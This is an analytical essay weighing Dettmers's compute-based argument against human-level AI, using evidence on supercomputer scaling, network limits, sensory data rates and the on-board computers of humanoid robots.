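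Nobody has a useful strict minimum for the computing power that human-level AI needs. A reader of Byrnes's 2021 reply suggested basing one on how fast a person could carry out a computer's operations by hand, since a computer that a person could imitate step by step in real time could hardly count as outperforming people. But that floor is around one operation per second, and every computer ever sold is above it. The evidence does not show where the true minimum lies between that floor and the computing power needed to copy a brain.

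Dettmers may be right that the promise of better algorithms is unfalsifiable. But his critics can dispute his conclusion that a singularity is unlikely this century without claiming that such algorithms will come, because he has not excluded them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept a brain figure as high as his but do not treat it as a floor. They call the brain the best starting point available and give an 80% chance that AGI will need computing power within four orders of magnitude of it in either direction. That range spans eight orders of magnitude, or about 27 doublings, which is wider than the whole gap Dettmers set out to measure.

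## Judging whether many chips can work as one brain

Even if researchers agreed on how much computation the brain does, they would still have to choose the right figure for a computer. A supercomputer achieves less than its total FLOP/s because its processors spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Dettmers thinks these delays get so much worse in larger machines that adding chips eventually stops helping.

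### Memory and network limits

The brain runs about 86 billion neurons at once, each of which is slow. In Dettmers's model, a neuron updates 200 times a second, while a GPU goes through more than a billion cycles. But the brain has little data to fetch, because its synapses store much of what it has learned and also do much of the computing. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips and has to move each number to the processor before using it.

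Memory bandwidth is the speed of that movement. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes the GPUs in Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Each can do up to 458 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only 2 terabytes a second, or one trillion such numbers. To keep the GPU busy, a program has to use every number it fetches about 460 times. Multiplying large matrices makes that possible because each number takes part in many multiplications. It would be much harder in a brain simulation that used each synaptic weight once, when a spike arrived, and then not again for a while.

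Memory matters too. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An Aurora GPU holds 128 gigabytes, so storing the synapses would take roughly 800 to 8,000 GPUs, whereas three could supply Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s at peak speed. A machine that matches the brain's FLOP/s may therefore lack the memory to match its abilities. However, if Byrnes is right that an adult brain stores at most 100 gigabytes of information, one GPU could have enough memory to match the brain's abilities without storing every synapse.

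A model that doesn't fit on one GPU has to be split between several, which then exchange results over a network. Bandwidth is how much data they can exchange per second, and latency is the delay before the data starts to arrive. Both get worse with distance. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training a large language model, gives a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes a second for links inside a rack of GPUs and 0.05 terabytes (400 gigabits) a second between racks, which is 36 times slower. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that latency was 7 times as high between racks as inside one, 15 times as high between zones of a data centre, and 30 times as high between buildings.

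### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that machines cannot divide among themselves limits how fast any number of them can finish it. If s is that part's share of the work and n is the number of machines, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and one hour of that work cannot be split among machines. With any number of machines, the job still takes more than an hour, so the speed-up never reaches 100. Real machines also have to coordinate, so the last two columns of the table add 7.2 seconds for each machine used.

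| Machines | Hours | Speed-up | Hours with coordination | Speed-up with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 50 | 2.19 | 46 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 67 | 1.90 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 91 | 3.10 | 32 |

Going from 100 machines to 1,000 adds 3.3 doublings of peak speed, but the job speeds up by less than one doubling even without coordination costs, and it slows down when they are included. Dettmers described this slowdown in 2015, writing that deep learning on a slow network eventually gets slower as computers are added.

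Engineers usually avoid the problem by giving a bigger machine a bigger job. In training, each group of GPUs can process different examples with the same model, and the groups then combine their corrections. Hatanpää and colleagues trained a weather-forecasting model this way on up to 10,080 of Aurora's nodes (individual computers) and kept 95% of the ideal speed. When they fixed the job at 140 examples per training step and went from 720 nodes to 2,880, it ran only 2.4 times as fast. Amdahl's formula gives that result if 22% of the work on 720 nodes was indivisible. In that case, no number of nodes could have made the job run more than 4.5 times as fast as it did on 720.

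A working brain is more like the fixed job than the growing one, because it has to keep up with one stream of experience. Good results in training therefore don't prove that many chips can run one mind quickly.

### LINPACK and HPCG

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a huge system of equations by multiplying dense matrices. Dettmers argued that LINPACK measures arithmetic and hardly tests memory or networks. He preferred the High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, or HPCG, whose equations contain mostly zeros, so processors have to fetch scattered numbers, do little with each, and exchange results often. Tianhe-2 scored 33.9 petaflops on LINPACK (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s) and 0.58 on HPCG, a difference of a factor of 58, or 5.9 doublings. Choosing HPCG therefore made Dettmers's date 11 years later at 1.8 years per doubling and 18 years later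 at 3 years per doubling.

LINPACK and HPCG scores are still far apart. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the list, reached 2,198 petaflops on LINPACK and 22 on HPCG, and El Capitan in California reached 1,809 and 17.4. Aurora reached 1,012 and 5.6, but *Aurora* (2025), an account of that machine's design, shows that its HPCG run used 4,096 nodes and its LINPACK run 9,234. Per node, Aurora's HPCG speed is about 1.25% of its LINPACK speed, close to the other two machines' ratios of about 1%.

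Dettmers's claim that even HPCG "dramatically overestimates" the speed available for deep learning has turned out to be wrong. The weather model sustained 10.21 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) on Aurora, about 740 times the HPCG speed per node. Part of the difference is that HPCG uses 64-bit numbers and the weather model uses mostly 16-bit ones, which chips process faster. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026) reports 11.64 exaflops on a lower-precision version of LINPACK, about 12 times the ordinary score. That leaves a factor of about 60 that precision doesn't explain. Lower precision is also fairer for comparisons with the brain, because few people think a synapse needs 64-bit accuracy.

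### The 2020 argument for a maximum size

Dettmers argued in a 2020 forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers, that AGI is physically impossible on classical computers. He wrote that chip parts cannot be smaller than atoms, and that smaller parts have more manufacturing defects. He added that a given area of chip can shed only so much heat, and that the fast memory on a chip does not speed up in proportion to its size. He expected chips to hit all these limits within a couple of years.

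He then considered using more chips. Because light travels at a fixed speed and networks scale badly, he concluded that clusters have a maximum size, beyond which adding chips reduces processing power. He said that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubles training time. He considered two orders of magnitude of further capability realistic and wrote that "anything beyond that is just wishful thinking". He saw quantum computers as the only way to go further, most likely in 2035 to 2037.

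Two details make the comment hard to test. Dettmers said that better-designed networks would bring one or two orders of magnitude, but not whether these were part of his two orders of magnitude or additional to them. He also required that AGI make no "silly" mistakes. He mostly agreed with another forecaster's dates for a system that made such mistakes but solved problems better than people on average.

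### Replies to the argument

Supporters of large clusters argue that the brain itself works in parallel. If each update takes 5 milliseconds, as in Dettmers's model, the brain has time for only 16 to 40 steps in a row before it recognises an object, so billions of units must share the work. Anyone who uses the brain as the benchmark therefore has to accept that at least one route to intelligence can be split very well across many units. Opponents reply that this describes a brain at work, whereas evolution needed a long sequence of generations to produce one, and AI that learns by trial and error may also need long sequences. But each person learns with the same parallel hardware, and trial-and-error learning can run in parallel too. Reflection AI, for example, generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs.

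The speed of light is only a weak limit for a system that thinks at human speed, since light covers about 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in 5 milliseconds. The network traffic may also be manageable. If neurons communicate only by spikes, and each fires once a second, sending every spike to every machine with a 37-bit label for its source neuron takes about 3.2 terabits a second, which four fast modern network links could carry. The traffic would be much higher if neurons send finer signals than spikes, and a system meant to think much faster than a person would have less time for each exchange.

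Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, recorded real AI jobs and calculated how long they would take on other networks. Delays of 1 to 50 microseconds, the normal range inside a data centre, barely affected two training jobs, but a delay of one millisecond nearly tripled the time per step of the larger one, which ran on 4,096 GPUs. For the smaller job, a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 128 GPUs, raising bandwidth from 100 to 200 gigabits a second roughly halved the training time, but going from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubled the cost of the network for a small gain. These are best-case estimates because they leave out congestion, and they hold the speed of the GPUs fixed. Faster GPUs would spend more of their time waiting for the network.

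Bandwidth hardly affected the larger job, Grok-1. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, the design Dettmers said would scale better. Such a model contains many smaller networks, or experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion weights and uses about 23 billion for each piece, so it does roughly 21 times less arithmetic than a model that used them all. That is 1.3 orders of magnitude, within the range Dettmers predicted.

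The saving doesn't extend to memory, because all the experts still have to be stored, and it creates traffic between the GPUs that hold them. When Si and colleagues ran such a model, the time per output step in one test grew from 48 milliseconds on 4 computers to 164 on 16, the kind of slowdown Dettmers described. They then rewrote the communication software so that each GPU sent only the data the others needed, without padding. The times fell to 26 milliseconds on 4 computers and 27 on 16, so the slowdown in that test came from the software, not from physical limits.

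Better hardware has helped as well. When Dettmers estimated that network bandwidth doubles every three years, 100-gigabit links were just becoming available. Microsoft's cluster in the study by Bonato and colleagues has 800-gigabit links, which is three doublings in about ten years, so he was nearly right about the rate. But builders also gave each GPU its own link and joined 72 GPUs in a rack with much faster connections. Wafer-scale chips go further by making each chip from a whole disc of silicon, so that less data has to leave it. Dettmers expected them to bring a huge boost, though not enough for AGI. Meta, Reflection AI and Argonne all built their large machines from GPUs instead.

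The last reply is that a computer doesn't have to be as compact or energy-efficient as a brain. Dettmers pointed out that the brain packs its computing far more densely than silicon can and uses only about 20 watts. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. That would power about two million brains. Density and energy matter a lot if a robot has to carry its computer or if a machine has to work more cheaply than a person. But they don't show that a machine can't match the brain, because its owner can spread it over several buildings.

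### Size and sustained speed in 2025 and 2026

For neural networks, engineers measure the sustained share of peak speed as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as the number of arithmetic operations the model needs per second at its actual running speed, divided by the hardware's peak FLOP/s. MFU falls when a GPU waits for data from memory, even if the GPU appears busy.

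The table compares it with the benchmark results. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine's theoretical peak. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) covers 608 training jobs that one research group ran over about two weeks in 2025.

| Machine or job | Work | Share of theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | LINPACK | 80% |
| Frontier | LINPACK | 66% |
| Aurora | LINPACK | 51% |
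| LineShine | HPCG | 0.8% |
| Aurora, about 60,000 GPUs | Training the weather model | 38% |
| 608 jobs, 8 to 5,888 GPUs each | Training, average | 25% |
| Beam, 6,144 GPUs | Training the language model | 21% |

Beam's share falls to 18% once Reflection AI counts the time lost to restarts. In December 2025, Dettmers and the researcher Dan Fu disagreed about, among other things, whether engineers can recover much of the idle capacity.

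The share of peak speed that a system sustains can rise as the system grows. On Aurora, a weather model with 1.3 billion weights sustained 22% of peak on 1,920 nodes, while one with 40 billion sustained 38% on 10,080, because the bigger model gave each GPU more to do between exchanges. Coordination does eventually reduce efficiency. *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data* (2026) reports almost ideal scaling up to 1,024 GPUs on Frontier and 6,144 on Aurora. Efficiency fell sooner on Frontier, though gradually, because its GPUs finished their own work faster and the fixed time spent synchronising became a larger share of the total.

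Si and colleagues at Meta built software for training jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs spread over several buildings. The coordination needed to start a job grew with the square of the number of GPUs. With the standard software, a job on 96,000 GPUs took more than four minutes to start, which is a serious delay when hardware faults force frequent restarts. The new software made start-up up to 11 times faster and cut the time per training step by up to 12%.

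Whole data centres are larger still. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites a November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. By that estimate, the two largest AI data centres, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the equivalent of 2.12 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Many of the biggest machines no longer appear on the TOP500, so a forecaster who treats the top-ranked machine as the best available computer, as Dettmers did, now starts from too low a figure.

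### Whether the cap has held

There is no sign of the maximum cluster size that Dettmers predicted. In 2020 Microsoft built a machine for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs. If these were V100s, the leading GPU at the time, their combined peak was about 1.25 exaflops. A job on 100,000 H100s has a peak of about 99 exaflops, nearly 80 times as much. By 2025 the hardware available to a single training job had already grown by almost the two orders of magnitude that he thought realistic, and the physical limits he expected within a couple of years had not stopped it. Including the compute saved by mixture-of-experts models, the gain is more than three orders of magnitude.

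The two largest sites average a peak of about 10^21 FLOP/s, more than 800 times the 2020 machine and close to Dettmers's 2015 figure for the brain. A site may run many jobs at once, so this doesn't prove that one job can use all of it. But a single job that sustained the usual quarter of peak on even half of such a site would be well beyond his two orders of magnitude. He was right that networks improve slowly and that much of a large machine's speed goes to waste, but the waste hasn't grown fast enough to cancel the gain from adding chips.

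### Mixing peak and sustained speeds

Peak speed is about 2.6 to 4.8 times sustained speed in the neural-network training jobs above, and about 100 times for HPCG, so comparing a peak speed with a sustained one can move the forecast date by years in either direction.

Comparing the brain's sustained activity with a machine's peak makes the predicted date too early. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is based on neurons' average firing rate, so it describes sustained work. An H100 has a peak of 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so one GPU appears to match one brain. At the 25% average utilization from the 608 training jobs, matching one brain takes four GPUs. The true number is probably higher, because the brain figure corresponds to running a model, which keeps a GPU less busy than training does.

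Dettmers made the opposite mistake in 2015. His model computes every synapse at every update, whether or not a signal has arrived, which is closer to a brain's peak activity than to its average. He compared that with Tianhe-2's speed on one of the least favourable benchmarks. Skipping silent synapses, as Byrnes suggested, removes about 3.3 doublings, and using LINPACK removes another 5.9. LINPACK overstates the speed a real neural network would reach, so about two of those doublings should be added back. Roughly seven of his 21 doublings therefore come from comparing a brain near peak activity with a machine running an unfavourable benchmark.

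## Counting the data that eyes, ears and skin deliver

The compute argument about robots rests on the assumption that a machine with human abilities must process as much data as a body's senses deliver, in real time. This could delay such machines because a robot might need extra FLOP/s to keep up with its cameras and touch sensors, and its developers might need an enormous amount of recorded experience to train it. In 2020 Dettmers, writing as tim_dettmers, noted that training on language needs very little input data, while training on images and videos needs a lot.

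### How much the nerves carry

Researchers measure these streams in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A nerve cell carries information if its signal changes with the scene and stays the same when the scene repeats.

Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, applied this idea to the retinas of guinea pigs. They showed each retina moving natural scenes 60 to 100 times and recorded its ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. They subtracted the variation between repeats, which is noise, from the total variation in the spikes. The average for each of seven cell types fell between 6 and 13 bits a second, and the total for the whole nerve, with about 100,000 axons, came to 875,000 bits a second. A human optic nerve has about a million axons, so it would carry nearly 9 million bits a second, close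 to the often-quoted figure of 10 million per eye.

That figure assumes that human cells behave like a guinea pig's and that no two cells send the same information. Neighbouring cells send partly overlapping information, so the true total is probably lower. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives an upper limit of 100 million bits a second, based on strong stimulation that makes each cell fire 50 times a second. Koch's cells averaged only 3 to 10 spikes a second. *The restless brain* gives 1 million bits a second for what leaves the retina. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* collects single-cell measurements that range from about 2 bits a second in rabbits to 21 in guinea pigs. Ten million bits a second per eye is a reasonable middle value, but it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

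Touch uses far fewer fibres. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. If each sent 10 bits a second, like a typical cell in the retinas Koch studied, the hand would send 170,000 bits a second. At Zheng and Meister's ceiling of 100 bits a second per fibre, it would send 1.7 million.

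Touch fibres are much sparser in the rest of the skin. Corniani and Saal (2020) reviewed their density by region in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* quotes their estimates as up to 241 fibres per square centimetre at the fingertips, 58 in the palm, and 9 to 13 on the arms, legs and trunk. An adult has about 18,000 square centimetres of skin, so the whole body has roughly 200,000 touch fibres, which would carry between 2 and 20 million bits a second.

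CD-quality stereo sound covers the range of human hearing and takes 1.4 million bits a second. With two eyes, the total is about 21 million bits a second at the lower rate per fibre and about 220 million at the ceiling. This leaves out smell, taste and the sensors in muscles. Zheng and Meister's larger figure for the senses, about a billion bits a second, is for what the receptor cells pick up, before the nerves transmit it.

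### Two cameras compared with two eyes

A high-definition image has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, and each pixel usually takes 24 bits. At 60 frames a second, one camera produces about 3 billion bits a second and two produce about 6 billion. Each optic nerve carries 10 million bits a second, so two cameras produce about 300 times as much data as two eyes send to the brain.

| Data stream | Million bits per second |
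|---|---|
| Two high-definition cameras, uncompressed | 6,000 |
| Cone cells of one eye | 1,600 |
| One optic nerve | 1 to 100, probably about 10 |
| One high-definition video stream, compressed | 5 to 8 |
| Touch from the whole skin | 2 to 20 |
| Touch from one hand | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| Stereo sound, uncompressed | 1.4 |

Zheng and Meister estimate that the cone cells, which detect light and colour, pick up 1.6 billion bits a second in each eye. They conclude that the retina compresses this at least tenfold before it reaches the optic nerve, and with Koch's figure the compression is about 180-fold. The data is reduced further in the brain, where *The restless brain* puts the flow into the receiving layer of the visual cortex at only 10,000 bits a second.

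A human brain never processes anything like a raw camera feed, so a robot that had to would be doing more than a person does. The eye saves data partly by seeing sharply only near the centre of gaze and moving that small area around. A robot could do the same by reading full detail from only part of each image. Ordinary video compression also works well. A high-definition stream takes about 5 million bits a second according to The New York Times (2024) and 8 million according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, so one stream needs about as much capacity as one optic nerve.

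A robot can keep everything if its computer can handle the full feed from its sensors, and the computing power this takes can be estimated. This is a possible reply to the objection that evolution has shaped the retina to discard what isn't needed, while engineers don't know which details a robot will need.

### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, compares the text used to train a large language model with the visual data a child receives. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his calculation. A large language model trains on about 10^14 bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 1 megabyte a second through the optic nerve, has also received about 10^14 bytes. LeCun concludes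 that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

His inputs are reasonable. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) also assumes 4,000 waking hours a year. One megabyte is 8 million bits, close to Koch's estimate for one eye. More precisely, the product is 5.8 × 10^13 bytes for one eye, or 1.2 × 10^14 for two.

An earlier version of LeCun's comparison favoured the child much more. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces it with a rate of 10 bytes a second per nerve fibre, which gives 10^15 bytes. LeCun compared this with 10^13 bytes of text and said the child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. Ten bytes (80 bits) a second is near the maximum for a strongly stimulated cell. The later version uses a rate per fibre about ten times lower and about ten times more text, so the child no longer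 has more data than the model. LeCun can still argue that the child gets its data in four years, and that the data concerns objects and movement.

Visual data is also plentiful. People upload 10^14 bytes of video to YouTube about every 30 minutes, according to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, a summary of a podcast interview.

But much of this data is redundant. One moment of vision looks almost exactly like the next, so 10^14 bytes of it contain far less new information than 10^14 bytes of text. LeCun regards the redundancy as useful, because a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another can learn only if the parts are related.

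But LeCun's own method weakens the link between data and computing. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that training a model to predict video pixel by pixel works badly because so much of the detail is unpredictable. He wants systems to learn a simplified representation of a scene that leaves out that detail, and to make predictions within that representation. Such a system would discard most of what its cameras deliver.

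Children also learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) calculates that the models it examined were trained on about 2.3 × 10^11 words, while a child gets roughly 10^8 by age 13. A child's sight and touch might make up the difference, and the paper cautions that children get much richer input than text.

Evidence from blind children suggests that sight isn't the main explanation. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), which reports on a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, though other research links seeing with faster learning. On the lower estimates above, the optic nerves carry more than four-fifths of the body's sensory data. Someone born blind therefore receives less than a fifth of the usual sensory data, or about 2.5 ×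 10^13 bytes in four years, and still reaches full human intelligence. A blind person's brain is also not five times smaller than a sighted person's, so the brain's computing power does not scale with its input.

LeCun could answer that blind children still handle objects, move around and hear what happens. That is a fair point about the kind of experience a mind needs, but by making it he would give up the claim that the volume of visual data is essential. A robot still needs vision for many jobs.

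### The touch data that robots lack

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, thinks robots are missing a different kind of data, touch. He argues that AI learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text only because engineers already had good ways of preparing the data. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that grew out of the telephone network. Image networks use convolution, which researchers modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models start with text split into common pieces of words. People have no comparable tradition of capturing, storing, transmitting or replaying touch.

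Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden to show that hands need touch. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Fingertips detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and muscles sense their own length and tension. A video of someone working records none of this, yet Brooks reports that the robot companies Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoid robots from such videos. He expected the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

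The evidence doesn't fully support that forecast. The woman still lit the match using the remaining feeling in her hand, although she had first learned the skill with full sensation. Brooks's company also sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors ask him why he bothers when humanoids are coming. He concedes that some tasks need little touch, and quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that a robot can fold towels with simple pinching and errors of one to three centimetres because it can see whether its grip is good.

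If Brooks is right, the delay in building capable robots comes from the time needed to invent sensors, collect recordings and work out what a robot should learn from them, and faster chips would not remove it. Even at its upper limit, touch data from one hand takes less capacity than a compressed video stream. Researchers have started collecting the recordings. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand attached, so that a person's finger movements control the robot's fingers while sensors on the robot's fingers record what they touch.

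### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister found that people act on about 10 bits a second of this incoming data, or about one part in 100 million of what the senses collect. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied his cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second. The activities Zheng and Meister compare range from about 5 to 50 bits a second.

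*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. At that rate, LeCun's four-year-old would take in 72 megabytes in 16,000 hours, about a millionth of LeCun's figure.

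People might also learn from what they see without noticing it. Zheng and Meister respond by citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex. The kittens had learned that the edges around them had orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is only about two bits of information. This shows that one simple statistic takes few bits to learn, but it doesn't show the same for everything a child learns by looking.

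Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. This objection matters more for robots, but even a generous allowance for these signals is small compared with vision. Sending a 16-bit command to each of a robot's 50 joints 1,000 times a second takes 800,000 bits a second, less than a tenth of what one optic nerve carries.

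Thinking could require a lot of computation despite the 10-bit figure. A chess program may examine millions of positions and then output a single move, which takes only a few bits to write down. Zheng and Meister do not know why the brain uses so many neurons to produce so little output.

### How many doublings the senses add

The data rate alone implies only a very low minimum for computing power. Two high-definition cameras deliver about 750 million colour values a second. A machine that performed one operation on each value would need about 10^9 FLOP/s, a million times less than Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. It would need even less if it ignored most of the values.

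Recognising what is in the camera images takes more computation. EfficientNet-B2, the image network in Carlsmith's estimate, uses about 10^9 FLOP on an image of 260 × 260 pixels, or roughly 15,000 FLOP per pixel. At that rate, processing every pixel from both cameras without compression takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 100, Carlsmith's factor for matching human vision, gives about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

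Adding this to a brain estimate of 10^15 raises it by half a doubling, or about a year at Dettmers's slower rates, and has a negligible effect on Dettmers's 10^21. It raises a low estimate such as Byrnes's 10^14 by just over two doublings, but the sum is still below the speed Dettmers used for Tianhe-2 in 2015. These increases are too large, because estimates for the whole brain already include the parts that process vision.

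Assuming that computing must grow in proportion to raw data would have a much bigger effect on the forecast, but the evidence doesn't support that assumption. Two cameras produce 300 times as much data as the optic nerves carry, so it would add eight doublings, or 15 to 25 years.

The formula for arrival dates does not cover training, where the volume of experience matters more. If a machine needed 10^15 FLOP/s to learn from experience as a child does, four years of waking life would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100 GPUs running at a quarter of peak speed could do that in six and a half hours. With Dettmers's figure for the brain instead, the same cluster would need nearly 800 years.

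Machines may also learn less from each hour of experience than children do. Language models learn from 2,300 times as many words as children. If a robot needed 2,300 times as much experience as a child, training would take the cluster about 20 months, at 10^15 FLOP for each second of experience. A data centre with a million H100s could finish in under a week, provided that someone had recorded more than 9,000 years of suitable experience.

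## Checking whether computing power is what limits robots

Working robots offer a way to test the compute argument. If computing power is what limits robots, a robot with a tiny fraction of a brain's FLOP/s should do little useful work, and connecting it to a data centre should make it much better.

### Networks that run at different speeds

Most humanoid robots use more than one neural network. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a common design in which a planning model works out how to do a task and sends the plan to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The planner can be slow. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner that Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, handles tasks that last several minutes. The joints need commands far more often, because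 a robot that starts to tip over has only a few tenths of a second to move a foot.

Many VLAs therefore contain a large network that interprets the scene and a small one that turns the interpretation into movement. The table gives three examples: Helix, from the American robot maker Figure; GR00T N1, from Nvidia; and π0, from the start-up Physical Intelligence.

| Network | Weights | Updates per second |
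|---|---|---|
| Helix, scene | 7 billion | 7 to 9 |
| Helix, movement | 80 million | 200 |
| Helix, balance (added in 2026) | 10 million | 1,000 |
| GR00T N1, scene | 1.3 billion | 10 |
| GR00T N1, movement | 0.9 billion | 120 |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 50 movements, sent in batches |

Sending movements in batches lets the robot keep moving while the model computes the next batch, so engineers can keep the large network in a data centre. Google's first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, took about a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into movements, but the robot still acted 50 times a second because each reply contained several movements. Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, also runs on cloud servers, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* notes the delay this causes. Google DeepMind also makes smaller VLAs that run on the robot itself. Its head of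 robotics, Parada, introduced the first in June 2025 in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*.

Memory bandwidth explains why the fast networks are so small. Nvidia's Jetson T5000, a computer for robots, reads 273 gigabytes a second from memory. It normally reads all of a network's weights for every update, so at one byte per weight, a network with 7 billion weights can update at most 39 times a second. A network that has to update 200 times a second on that computer can have at most about 1.4 billion weights, even if nothing else uses the memory.

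### How far on-board computers are from a brain

Many robots use Nvidia's Jetson modules. The developer version of the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid that appears in two of the tests below, carries a Jetson Orin NX. The next table lists four modules on sale in 2025 or 2026, the speeds Nvidia advertises for them, and the number of doublings between those speeds and three estimates of the brain's computing speed: Carlsmith's central figure, the top of his preferred range, and Dettmers's 2015 figure. The last row shows a data centre with a million H100 GPUs.

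| Computer | Advertised operations per second | Memory | Doublings to 10^15 | Doublings to 10^17 | Doublings to 1.075 × 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX | 10^14 | 16 GB | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 2.75 × 10^14 | 64 GB | 2 | 9 | 22 |
| Jetson T4000 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 64 GB | reached | 6 | 20 |
| Jetson T5000 | 2.07 × 10^15 | 128 GB | reached | 6 | 19 |
| One million H100s | 10^21 | 80 million GB | reached | reached | about 0 |

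The advertised Jetson speeds are too high for a comparison with the brain. They apply to 8-bit numbers on the Orin modules and 4-bit numbers on the T modules, and only when half the numbers are zero, so that the chip can skip half the arithmetic. A program that can't skip any arithmetic has half the advertised speed available. If it uses a quarter of that, as the average training job did, it runs at an eighth of the advertised speed, which adds three doublings to the Jetson rows.

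A T5000 then sustains about 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is more than Byrnes's upper limit for AGI, but it would take two more doublings to reach Carlsmith's central figure and 22 to reach Dettmers's. Dettmers counted 21 doublings for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, so by his estimate a robot's computer in 2025 was about as far from matching a brain as Tianhe-2 had been. At his two slower rates, on-board computers would reach Carlsmith's figure around 2030 and his own between 2065 and 2091.

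Connecting a robot to a data centre closes most of the gap. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, 400 H100s supply 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. Reaching Dettmers's figure would take about 4.3 million H100s, roughly twice as many as the two largest AI data centres have combined. One doubling of that combined capacity would be enough, although all of it would have to serve a single robot.

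Robots already in use run on much less computing power than the brain estimates. Each update of Helix's large network takes about two operations per weight for each token, a small piece of an image or text. If an update covers 500 tokens, eight updates a second need about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about four doublings below Carlsmith's estimate and 24 below Dettmers's. Figure has shown robots using Helix to sort parcels and fold towels. These demonstrations show that robots can start doing useful physical work many doublings below the high brain estimates, though they don't show how much computing power a robot with all of a person's abilities would need.

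### Trials in factories and elsewhere

In November 2026, Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, used a vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model as Google DeepMind's most capable. The robot took loose metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in the order each car needed. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) reports a 96% success rate and that Google described the work as a pilot. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the models improved a great deal in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory.

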